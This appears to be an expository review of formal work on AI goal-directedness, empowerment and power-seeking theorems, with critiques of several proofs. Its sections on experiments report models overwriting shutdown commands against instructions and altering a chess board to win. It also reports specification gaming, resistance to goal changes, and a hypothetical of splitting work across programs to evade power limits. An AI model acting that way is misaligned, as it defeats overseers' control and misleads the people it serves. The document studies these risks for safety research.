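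For a language model, the choice of outcome matters even more. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing its own actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, that maximum is 16.6 bits per fragment, regardless of the text's content. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against scoring a language model on the text it outputs. An observer could instead score the model on something outside the text, such as whether a program runs, but might miss the goal the model is pursuing. A low score shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of a goal.

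When the utility function is unknown, an algorithm can search for the one that gives the highest goal-directedness score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a windy grid with a cliff along one edge. Measured against the reward it was optimising, the optimal policy scored 37.8 (in natural-log units) when the goal was a single square. It scored only 16.8 when the goal was three squares long, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing it. When the algorithm searched for a utility function, the score for the larger goal rose to 33.6. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it looked more strongly directed at those than at the goal it had been given. The search can miss the best function. For the single square, it found one that scored 34.3, less than the known reward.

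The method requires running alternative policies in the system's environment, which may be infeasible for large systems. The score also depends on the situations the system encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first move can lead to different places and receive very different scores.

### Control without goals, and goals with little control

Proposition 3.3 is the clearest link between goal-directedness and empowerment. If a system's actions have no effect on a variable, the system has zero empowerment over it. The proposition proves that such a system also can't be goal-directed towards that variable, so a positive MEG score requires some influence.

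The amount of influence is another matter. In the following cases the mouse can see the cheese and then chooses a direction. Empowerment here means the capacity of the channel from its choice to whether it gets the cheese:

| Mouse | Empowerment (bits) | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese and always gets it | 1 | 1 |
| Could always get the cheese but moves at random | 1 | 0 |
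| Always moves towards the cheese, which raises its chance from 49% to 51% | 0.0003 | 1 |
| Always moves towards the cheese, but a coin toss decides whether it gets any | 0 | 0 |

The second mouse has full control but no goal. The third gets the highest possible score despite having almost no control, because MEG measures how consistently a system tries, not how much its effort changes the outcome. Limiting an AI system's empowerment therefore doesn't limit its goal-directedness unless it removes all influence over the outcome in question. A system without any goal can also have enough influence to do harm by accident.

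Measures of goal-directedness and empowerment behave alike along a causal chain. Suppose a system's decisions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the system must then be at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. Its empowerment over tomorrow's state is also at least as great, because its decisions can't convey more information to next week's state than to tomorrow's. An observer who suspects a system has long-term goals can therefore look for evidence in its short-term effects, as long as the description of tomorrow's state includes everything relevant. This result doesn't establish whether pursuing a goal also leads a system to seek more power.

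### Plasticity

Goals require a system to respond to the world as well as influence it, at least when the right action depends on circumstances. Abel and colleagues measure this responsiveness, which they call *plasticity*, as the directed information from a system's observations to its actions. For an agent $\lambda$ in an environment $e$ over $n$ steps,

$$\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,e)=I(O_{1:n}\to A_{1:n}).$$

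The mouse that moves towards the cheese 80% of the time has 0.28 bits of plasticity, the same as its MEG score, because its only response to what it sees serves the goal. If the cheese is always on the right, however, a mouse that always runs right scores 1 bit on MEG but has no plasticity.

Abel and colleagues show that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The result holds because the environment receives the agent's actions and sends back observations, so it has the same mathematical form as the agent with the roles reversed. In a conversation, an assistant's plasticity is the person's influence over its replies. The person's plasticity is the assistant's influence over what the person says, which matters for questions of manipulation.

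They also prove that the two quantities compete. The information that flows from actions to observations and the information that flows back add up to the total mutual information between the two sequences. That total can't exceed the entropy of either one. Over the same $n$ steps, with $|\mathcal A|$ possible actions and $|\mathcal O|$ possible observations,

$$\mathfrak{E}(\lambda,e)+\mathfrak{P}(\lambda,e)\le n\,\min(\log_2|\mathcal A|,\log_2|\mathcal O|).$$

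(The published formula counts one step fewer, which appears to be a mistake, since it would fail for a single action with a reliable effect.) Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and the lamp flickers at random, so the mouse can learn from the lamp but not control it. At the other end, the lever fully controls the lamp, so the mouse has nothing to learn from it. The rooms in between allow some learning and some control.

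In this theorem, $\mathfrak{E}$ is effective empowerment. If the weather makes each reading cold or warm at random, a working thermostat has 1 bit of plasticity per step, so by the theorem it has no effective empowerment over its readings. This limit does not apply to what the thermostat could do if it behaved differently.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both some plasticity and some empowerment. This excludes a stone that does the same thing whatever happens. It includes a language-model agent that reads messages and acts on them, and a thermostat whenever it both reacts to the room and affects what it senses later. The mirror result creates a difficulty, because if the thermostat has both quantities, so does the room, and the room must count as an agent too. Abel and colleagues discuss another difficulty, which is that plasticity is zero in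 any deterministic environment because the agent's own past actions determine everything it observes. A chess program would therefore stop being an agent against an opponent with completely predictable replies. They suggest that a version based on the agent's limited memory could avoid this.

### Does agency depend on the observer?

The verdicts so far have varied with the observer's list of goals, choice of variables and idea of what counts as a policy. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They adopt a standard four-part account of agency and claim that each part requires a choice by the observer:

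1. **Individuality.** An agent is separate from its surroundings, but there are often many plausible places to draw the boundary. A thermostat could include the heater. A language-model agent could be the model alone, or the model with its instructions, memory files and tools. Properties such as which policy is optimal can change with the boundary.
2. **Source of action.** An agent originates its own actions. Whether a causal model shows this depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this about their own procedure: if the model leaves out an agent's real goal, the procedure labels the direct causes of that goal as goals instead.
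3. **Normativity.** An agent has goals, but any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could "want" exactly that, and if the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to decide which goals are meaningful.
4. **Adaptivity.** An agent changes its behaviour in response to its inputs. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive by one standard. By another it isn't, because the rule itself never changes.

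They conclude that agency also depends on the observer's frame of reference, since it requires all four properties. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

The premises support the claim that observers have to make choices more strongly than the claim that those choices are arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people can agree on a frame and then measure the speed. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict behaviour, which would make some frames better than others. Even so, a safety rule needs to specify its frame. For example, if a rule limited the power of each AI agent separately, a system could get around it by splitting its work among several programs that each had little power.

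Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has very little agency, and a grain of sand in a current has none. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust counts as a simple agent. Many current AI agents can plan and form subgoals, although people still set most of their final goals. Such a profile is more informative than a yes-or-no classification, but Chai and Railton don't give a formula for combining the capacities or comparing two systems.

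### Tests on language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but not use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's willingness to use its capabilities. For example, a model might measure objects accurately when measuring is the whole task, but guess their sizes when it needs them for a larger project. A poor result on the project would then suggest weak goal-directedness. The paper tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require them to combine several abilities, and found that most were not fully goal-directed. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

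This definition can count a weak model that does its best as fully goal-directed, whereas MEG would give it a low score if its mistakes made its behaviour close to random. However, the experimenter supplies the goal for the test, so a model that neglects the task to pursue some other goal would look undirected.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds deliberate changes to the environment, which brings it closer to Kenton and colleagues' approach. The agent's behaviour was robust to changes that left the task equally difficult and to goals that required intermediate steps. It was sensitive to the task's difficulty and to goal-like objects irrelevant to the task. These objects are a problem for any purely behavioural score, because an observer can't easily tell whether an agent that pursues one is confused or wants it.

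The paper therefore also uses probes, simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, to test whether information about the goal is present before and after the model reasons about its next move. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested that internal evidence could show which variables a system's goals involve, and might be more reliable than behavioural evidence when circumstances change. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, an experimenter would have to alter the information and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

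## Whether pursuing goals leads an AI to seek power

Many AI safety researchers expect an AI that pursues a goal to also seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A program that proves theorems could use more computers, one that runs a shop could use more money, and neither can achieve anything after someone switches it off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims serve so many final goals. Sceptics reply that the worry comes from treating machines as if they had human-like instincts, which they need not have.

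In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and colleagues formalized part of the thesis that pursuing goals leads an AI to seek power. Their theorems rely on counting reward functions and assume nothing about instincts.

### Counting reward functions

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to room A. The right corridor is equally long and leads to a choice between rooms B and C. The robot stays permanently in whichever room it enters. The rooms are worth 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. The robot should go left in the two orders where A is worth 10, and right in the other four.

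The proof uses a swap instead of this list. The right branch contains a copy of the left one, with the right corridor in place of the left and room B in place of A. If a reward function makes left strictly better, exchanging the rewards of the two corridors and of rooms A and B makes right strictly better, because the right branch then offers everything the left branch did before. Each rearrangement that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so at least as many favour right as left. Room C, which has no counterpart on the left, adds further rearrangements that favour right. By a similar argument, the right branch has more POWER (the average value an optimal agent could obtain) under most rearrangements of the reward distribution.

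This works for any reward function, including a carefully designed one. But the conclusion is about the rearrangements of that function as a group, and the original may be one of those that favour left.

The theorem also has strict conditions:

- **Symmetry.** The copy must be exact, including its probabilities. If the right-hand corridor traps the robot for good one time in a hundred, the theorem no longer applies, although the robot's situation has hardly changed. The robot must also have no way to reach the rooms except by choosing at the fork.
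- **Optimality.** The robot must act optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which it can observe.
- **Discounting.** With an exact copy, the result holds at every discount factor. If the right corridor is longer, the branches no longer match step by step, and a different theorem has to take over. It covers agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, for which only the final situation matters. Turner and colleagues left the link to agents with a discount factor just below 1 for future work.

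The average-reward theorem has a corollary about shutdown, defined as a state the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in either of two other states, most rearrangements of rewards among states make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The corollary applies equally to settling in any other single state, such as one spot on the floor. But a robot can cross that spot and move on, whereas it can avoid ending up in shutdown only by never entering it.

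The action that gains more power is not always the optimal one. In one counterexample, rewards are drawn independently between 0 and 1. One action leads towards three final states and a POWER of 3/4, while another leads towards only two of those states and a POWER of 2/3. The second action is optimal twice as often, because the first is a detour unless the third state has the highest reward.

### Agents that are not optimal

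Real systems are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a weaker condition than optimality. They call a decision rule with an adjustable parameter, such as a utility function, *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the parameter can shift the rule's choices from the first set to the second. Suppose each of $n$ rearrangements shifts the choices this way for every parameter setting that favours the first set, and the rearrangements never produce the same setting twice. Then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the second set as the first.

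They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can die at once or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple, and the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table counts how many of the six orders make survival or death more likely:

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Equally likely | Death likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
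| Picks the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random among utilities of at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks death | 0 | 0 | 6 |

Only the last rule is not retargetable. The table shows that the result applies broadly but implies little about motives. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible survives as often as one that tries to do well, and an agent that picks its outcome at random survives two-thirds of the time. Survival is more common because it leads to more outcomes, whether or not the agent is using it as a means to anything.

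The prediction also depends on what the parameter controls. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has five actions. Suppose every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal. A rule that scores final outcomes will usually select climbing down, because most outcomes require survival. A rule that scores the actions themselves will select one of the four fatal actions for most parameter settings.

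Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods are more retargetable. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can direct it to anything outside. An algorithm that explores well can learn to fetch whatever its designers reward. They infer that sufficiently capable training methods will tend to produce power-seeking agents, but acknowledge that extending this from games to real-world agents is speculative.

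### From theorems to trained networks

Both theorems give every rearrangement of a reward function equal weight, but designers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues accept this objection but reply that a reward function without bad incentives may still be hard to find. That is plausible, but counting rearrangements can't show how often designers will fail.

Turner and Tadepalli note that reward changes a network during training but doesn't guarantee that the network will pursue reward in new situations. A theorem about agents that maximise a reward function therefore doesn't directly describe a network trained with that function. The theorem about retargetable rules could cover the training process as a whole, but only if rearranging the rewards redirects the trained network's behaviour in the required way, which nobody has shown for large language models. The theorems also don't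 establish that an agent that gains POWER takes it from people.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, one job might offer more money and another more influential colleagues, and which gives the agent more power might depend on what it wants to do. The theorems avoid this problem by requiring an exact copy, which excludes such cases.

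The best reply also comes from Tarsney, who argues that the claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that controls nearly everything can have both the money and the colleagues, so the problem of ranking mostly disappears. The claim is therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary office assistant will do, but it is more useful for the cases that worry safety researchers most.

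Experiments have mostly used rough proxies for power-seeking. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of them. Models playing chess against a strong program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after being told they could not win by normal play. Models working on maths problems sometimes overwrote a shutdown command, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. Such behaviour is worrying whatever its cause, but it may reflect persistence at a task more than a general tendency to gain power.

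Azarm and Wei (2026), in *SysAdmin*, tested for power-seeking more directly. They put frontier models in charge of a realistic Linux system and looked for self-preservation, growing autonomy, resource acquisition, changes to the environment and concealment. After they corrected for bias in the automated judging, the estimated rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5% for each model. When they explicitly prompted models to seek power, the benchmark detected it every time. The low estimates are therefore unlikely to be due to a test that can't detect power-seeking, although unprompted power-seeking may be subtler.

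Azarm and Wei found that specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a task but not its purpose, was more pronounced than power-seeking. Resistance to changes in the model's goals was also more pronounced. Instrumental convergence predicts this resistance as well as power-seeking, since an agent with a new goal is less likely to achieve the old one. The low figures for power-seeking are therefore only partial evidence against the thesis.

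### Does a universal AI maximise empowerment?

In these arguments, power is a means to reward. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an ideally intelligent agent would also seek power for its own sake. A LessWrong post about the paper, with the same title, goes further and calls power-seeking an unavoidable by-product for such agents.

The argument concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner, which no computer could run. AIXI weights every computable hypothesis about its environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined a variant called Self-AIXI, which plans less. It predicts its own future behaviour with a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, and picks the action that would be best if its later actions followed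 that prediction.

Hayashi and Takahashi start from the guessing method for estimating mutual information. The estimate falls short of the true value by the average mismatch between the network's guesses about the actions and the correct probabilities. They then substitute the optimal policy $\pi^*$ for the correct probabilities and $\zeta$ for the guesses, which gives

$$\text{variational empowerment} = I(\text{actions};\text{outcomes}) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{\text{KL}}(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big].$$

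Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how badly $\zeta$ predicts the optimal policy's actions and is zero when $\zeta$ matches that policy. The paper argues that as the agent learns, this term goes to zero and variational empowerment reaches its maximum.

The formula for the shortfall is derived, but the substitution simply equates the guessing method with a policy, and the two are different. The guessing method works backwards from an outcome to the action that caused it, while a policy gives the probability of an action before it happens. If a person picks among four doors at random, their policy gives the kitchen door a probability of 1/4, but an observer who then finds them in the kitchen gives that door a probability of 1.

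Even if we accept the substitution, the conclusion doesn't follow. Removing the mismatch makes the estimate accurate but doesn't change the agent's influence, just as a person gains no influence when a network learns to distinguish the study from the workshop. Learning the optimal policy can reduce effective empowerment, which is zero over a single step for any agent that always takes the one best action. It can also reduce strict empowerment. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for staying in a locked cupboard, the optimal policy is to go in and stay there.

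The claim that the mismatch disappears also has problems. Catt and colleagues' Self-AIXI has no term for it. Hayashi and Takahashi add one with a weight $\lambda$, and setting $\lambda$ to zero recovers the original agent. To compute this term, the agent would need to know the optimal policy, which it is trying to learn. Their sign for $\lambda$ is also inconsistent. With the positive value in their main definition, the term penalises actions that the optimal policy favours more than $\zeta$ does.

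The argument that the mismatch vanishes relies on Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI. The proof shows that the two agents' expected rewards converge, but different policies can earn the same expected reward. It also depends on a condition that Catt and colleagues only conjecture. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) consider the assumptions unjustified. Without them, they prove the weaker result that a version of Self-AIXI that sometimes acts at random comes close to optimal performance.

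The link from universal intelligence to empowerment is assumed, not proved. However, if designers add a bonus for empowerment, the agent will prefer more control whenever its options are otherwise equal. This is a good reason to be cautious about using such bonuses to encourage exploration, but it doesn't show that every ideal agent already has such a preference.

### Penalising the agent's own power

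If gaining power helps with most reward functions, a designer can use a sample of them to detect gains in power. Attainable utility preservation uses such a sample as the agent's auxiliary goals. For each goal, it compares the best total reward the agent could expect after an action with the best it could expect after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the sizes of these changes, whether gains or losses, divided by the sum of the totals after doing nothing and multiplied by a strength λ. Suppose the auxiliary totals add up to 100 if the agent does nothing, and copying a set of keys would raise each of them, for a combined total of 120. The penalty is then 0.2λ.

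In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds in 2019. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck, bumping into a person and disabling its off-switch. It also had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back, and let a moving pallet pass. They compared the full method, which used a perfect model to look nine steps ahead, with several variants:

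| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Learns without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Penalises only losses of ability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Compares with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Compares with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
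| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Relative reachability, a rival penalty for losing access to states, failed the tests with the off-switch and the vase.

The agent's behavior depends heavily on what it compares the world with. An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop changes that would happen anyway, so it blocks the pallet. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted rescues the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent. The full method avoids both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

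That comparison can miss delayed effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, with a reward of 1 per step, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the off-switch. If it does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so disabling it immediately appears to gain only 1. Compared with being shut down, the gain is 250 at Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996. The full method accounts for this larger gain by simulating several further steps of inaction, which requires a good model of the world.

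The strength of the penalty, λ, is also hard to set. The side effects return if λ is too low. If λ is above 1, the agent never completes a task when doing so ends the episode, because it would lose all its ability to pursue the auxiliary goals and the penalty would exceed the reward of 1.

The formula has two further weaknesses. It divides by the agent's current ability, so the penalty for gaining power shrinks as the agent grows stronger. A gain of 20 incurs a penalty of 0.2λ when the total is 100, but only 0.02λ when it is 1,000. The formula also counts only what the agent itself could achieve, so an agent that set up an independent program to do its task might incur little penalty, however powerful that program became.

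*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses the choice of λ by adjusting it during operation. It also replaces the auxiliary totals with arbitrary scoring functions, so the idea can be used where nobody can compute those totals. The method has a proven guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, which holds for finite amounts of data. Such a guarantee suits frequent, recoverable mistakes but offers less protection against an AI that seizes power, since a single success could be irreversible and would barely change the long-run rate.

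## Whether empowering people benefits them

An assistant that empowers people is worth having only if empowerment makes them better off. Proponents hope that people with more influence over events will get more of what they want, whatever that is. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* offers a theorem to this effect and presents it as the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. The researcher Jacob Cannell goes further, arguing that in the long run a plan to gain power is the same as a plan to fulfil people's values.

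### A lower bound on reward

The theorem concerns effective empowerment, added up over all future steps with a discount. Write $\mathcal{E}_\gamma$ for this total. Write $J$ for the discounted reward the person obtains, averaged over the goals they might have and scaled so that it can't exceed 1. Theorem 3.1 states that, for a discount factor γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J,$$

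where β is the person's reliability in the Boltzmann model and $e \approx 2.718$. The information is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). At β = 1, a person with 0.01 nats of effective empowerment would be sure of an average reward of at least 0.27. At β = 2 the guarantee would be half as large, because a more reliable person responds to smaller differences in reward, so their actions can carry the same information with less at stake.

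One of the theorem's four assumptions is that rewards are uniformly distributed. This means that a single unit of reward is divided among all the states of the world, with every possible division equally likely. The paper then subtracts the average, so that people whose behaviour has nothing to do with their goals score zero. (The formula as printed doesn't quite do this, apparently because of a misplaced bracket.) In a world with 1,000 states, a person's favourite state gets only about 0.75% of the reward on average. Real people care a great deal about a few things and not at all about many others, such as most arrangements of a panel of lamps. The paper notes that other distributions would need a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. To supply that term, the designer would have to know something about what people want.

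The second assumption is that some combination of policies gives the person a chance of reaching every state. The third is that the person is Boltzmann-rational and takes the assistant's policy into account when judging what each action is worth. The last is that γ is close enough to 1, which means a very long horizon.

Even a correct theorem of this form would guarantee little to one person with one goal. Suppose ten rooms have doors that jam half the time, and an assistant can fix nine of the doors by permanently sealing the tenth. Averaged over the ten possible goals, the chance of success would rise from 50% to 90%, but for someone who wants the tenth room, it would drop from 50% to zero. The paper interprets the average in several ways, including as uncertainty about one person's goal and as a population of people with different goals. Under the second interpretation, the people who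 want the tenth room are worse off.

A person's reward can also fall while its lower bound rises. If the average reward is 0.8 and the guaranteed minimum is 0.2, an assistant could double the minimum to 0.4 while the average reward fell to 0.5.

### Checking the proof

The proof first considers what happens as γ approaches 1, which moves the "later state" in the definition of empowerment further into the future. It assumes that the direct effect of any single action has worn off by then. For example, whether someone went to the kitchen or the study this morning makes no difference to where they will be in ten years.

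A choice made in the morning can still carry information about a state far in the future, because it reveals what the person wants, and what they want affects where they will spend their time. The action is linked to the later state only through the reward function, so it can't reveal more about that state than it does about the reward function. In the limit of long horizons, empowerment no longer measures control in the ordinary sense. An observer who sees someone cook breakfast can predict that they will still be cooking in ten years, even though this breakfast won't be the cause.

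However, the reachability assumption doesn't guarantee that the effects of an action wear off. Suppose the person in the hall can enter the kitchen or the study, and the door they use locks permanently behind them. They can reach every state from the start, so the assumption holds, but their first choice determines which room they stay in. If their goal is equally likely to favour either room, they have 1 bit of effective empowerment, or 0.69 nats. Since $J$ can't exceed 1, the theorem would limit a person with β = 1 to $1/e^2$, or about 0.14 nats.

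The next part of the proof limits how much an action can reveal about the reward. Lemma B.2 considers a Boltzmann-rational choice among options whose values lie between 0 and 1. It shows that knowing those values reduces an observer's uncertainty about the choice by at most $(\beta/e)^2$ nats. This is correct. Lemma B.3 then replaces the range of the values, which is at most 1, with the average value the person obtains:

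$$I(R;A) \;\le\; \left(\frac{\beta}{e}\,\mathbb{E}[Q]\right)^2.$$

We can check this step with a small example. A person chooses once between two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Each action is equally likely to be the better one, and β = 1. The person knows which is better and picks it with probability $e/(e+1)$, or 73.1%.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the action before the observer knows the reward | 0.693 nats |
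| Uncertainty about the action once the observer knows the reward | 0.582 nats |
| Information the action carries about the reward | 0.111 nats |
| Limit according to Lemma B.3, $(0.731/2.718)^2$ | 0.072 nats |

The information exceeds the limit. An intermediate line of the proof uses the person's gain over random choice, 0.231, instead of their whole reward, and gives an even lower limit of 0.007. The error arises because how strongly a goal influences a choice depends on the gap between the best and worst options, which can be large even when the average reward is modest. This example doesn't refute the theorem, because it involves a single choice and the lemma describes the long run, but it does show that the reason given for this step is insufficient.

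The theorem also fails in worlds where the effects of actions wear off. Suppose the person chooses at every step which of two rooms to enter or stay in next, and the doors never lock. With γ = 0.99, each choice affects only about 1% of the total reward, so a person with β = 1 chooses almost at random. Each action shifts the probability of a given later state from 50% to 50.5%, or 0.00005 nats. Over the roughly 100 steps that count, this adds up to 0.005 nats, whose square root is about 0.07. The person's average reward is only about 0.0008 better than chance, so the right-hand side of the theorem is about 0.0003.

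Raising γ further makes the mismatch worse. Both sides shrink towards zero as γ approaches 1, but the right-hand side shrinks faster. The mistake in the proof is to infer that the inequality holds for every γ near 1 because it holds in the limit, where both sides are zero.

The theorem is therefore false as stated, so it doesn't prove the link between effective empowerment and reward. The last of the preprint's three versions is dated 16 January 2025. Song and colleagues later cited the bound as the inspiration for using empowerment to evaluate language-model agents. Their results don't depend on the proof, because they treat the connection with reward as a hypothesis and test it by measuring correlations. The original paper's experiments with assistants don't depend on the proof either.

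A weaker version of the faulty step does hold for a single choice:

$$I(R;A) \;\le\; \beta\left(\mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{person}}] - \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{random}}]\right).$$

If someone's choice gives information about what they want, they must be doing better than chance. The information is at most the average of $\ln\left(k\,p(a|R)\right)$, where $k$ is the number of options. Under the Boltzmann formula, this logarithm equals $\beta Q(a)$ minus the logarithm of the average of $e^{\beta Q}$ over the options. The logarithm of that average is at least $\beta$ times the average of $Q$, so the information is at most $\beta$ times the average amount by which the chosen option's $Q$ exceeds the mean over all options. In the example, this gives 0.111 ≤ 0.231.

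But this bounds how much the choice reveals about the goal, not effective empowerment. A person who tosses a coin to choose between two open doors has 1 bit of effective empowerment but does no better than chance. Heitzig and Potham do prove a link between channel capacity and the ability to reach goals (Proposition 3), but only for a single choice by a person who makes no mistakes.

### The argument from the long run

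Jacob Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, starts from instrumental convergence. Whatever people want, they will probably first want health, knowledge and money. An AI system could therefore serve them without an accurate model of their values, by making them more powerful. Cannell thinks such a system would need much the same abilities as one that seeks power for itself, and would differ mainly in whose power it tries to increase.

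In the comments on his post, he gives a more formal version. Let $V(w_t)$ be the value of the world at time $t$ according to a person's true values, let $P(w_t)$ be the person's power, and let $f$ turn a score into the plan that maximises it. Then

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1} f\left(\sum_t \gamma^t P(w_t)\right) \approx f\left(\sum_t \gamma^t V(w_t)\right).$$

Cannell claims that, for a sufficiently patient person, the plan that maximises power is about the same as the plan that maximises what they value, and he attributes this to theorems about convergence. Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorems are weaker, since they concern most rearrangements of a reward function and don't show that one plan suits every goal.

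The claim is also false for some simple goals. Suppose a person wants to spend their life in a workshop whose door locks behind anyone who enters. To keep their options open, they would have to stay in the hall forever. Patience doesn't resolve this conflict, because the more they value the future, the more they lose by staying outside. Pursuing the goal and keeping options open require the same actions only at the start. If the workshop door is still locked, the person has to search for the key either way.

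Cannell has a better argument based on uncertainty. Human values are complicated and change over time, so errors in any model of them will compound. A forecast of what people will want in the distant future therefore has to assign probability to many possible goals, and power is useful for most of them. The theorem's assumption of uniformly distributed rewards is an extreme version of this idea. The argument supports giving people resources that they can use in many ways, but not stopping them from using those resources once they know what they want.

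Steven Byrnes's main objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022) is that empowering people may not benefit them. He separates what people ultimately want, such as friendship, beauty and fun, from the power they would use to get it. An AI system that maximises people's future power has an incentive to stop them from giving up any of it for the things they value. It also has an incentive to change their desires so that they no longer want to make that exchange.

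Cannell replies that the AI should maximise people's power at a fixed date so that they can pursue their values afterwards. His example is an AI built to make people as powerful as possible in 2048, whose goal would not cover how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes accepts that an AI with this goal would avoid his objection. But if the target date is always a year away, the time for using that power never comes, because the AI always favours people having more power a year later.

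A fixed date has drawbacks too. The AI has no reason to care what happens after 2048 or how people became powerful before then. In the comments on Cannell's post, Byrnes compares two plans. In one, the AI gathers resources on Monday and gives them to a person on Tuesday. In the other, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power, which makes them better at acquiring resources from Tuesday onwards. Byrnes can't see how a formula for empowerment would allow the first plan and rule out the second. Cannell answers that an AI more capable than people would find it easier to create the wealth itself. That may be true, but it only makes brainwashing inefficient, and the objective still gives the AI no reason to avoid brainwashing when it works.

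Charlie Steiner, another commenter on the post, compares changing values to water running downhill to the ocean. His concern is that many different starting values could lead to the same final values, with no trace of the originals. If an AI persuaded everyone to want power for its own sake, a kind person and a sadist would end up with the same goals. Cannell replies that a system that increases people's ability to reach their long-term goals has no incentive to alter those goals, and that it would have to preserve people's identity for the power to count as theirs. He concedes that it might have an incentive to make people more patient. Steiner considers the identity requirement a weak safeguard, since the AI would treat it as a constraint and change everything the constraint allowed.

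Cannell also argues that many human values, including curiosity, fun and the desire for status, are means to power or forms of the drive for it, so an AI that maximised power would mostly preserve them. Byrnes thinks this gets Goodhart's law backwards. If friendship is only a rough guide to power, a strong optimiser will find ways to increase power without preserving friendship. For example, a system of automated contracts might coordinate people better than trust does, and people who no longer felt any need for trust or friendship might then count as more empowered. Cannell responds that a detailed model of human values is least reliable in unfamiliar futures. Both are right about the risk in the other's approach, but the unreliability of a detailed model doesn't show that power is a good substitute.

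### When more options are not better

The disagreement is easier to judge in ordinary cases, where people knowingly give up options for something they value.

A woman has saved for years and wants to spend half the money on a year off work. If the number of things she could buy is proportional to her savings, spending half her savings lowers her power by 1 bit, whether she has ten thousand pounds or ten million. An assistant that maximises her power a year from now therefore has the same reason to discourage the spending however rich she becomes.

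Cannell answers that much spending converts one kind of power into another. Money spent on an evening with friends strengthens relationships, and a trip in a submarine provides knowledge and a good story. He accepts that an expensive meal eaten alone does sacrifice future options, and that an AI maximising only empowerment would always advise against it. The "almost" in his title refers to such cases. He proposes giving the AI a learned model of what people value in the short term and a discount rate that matches theirs. He expects this to be much easier than modelling their long-term values.

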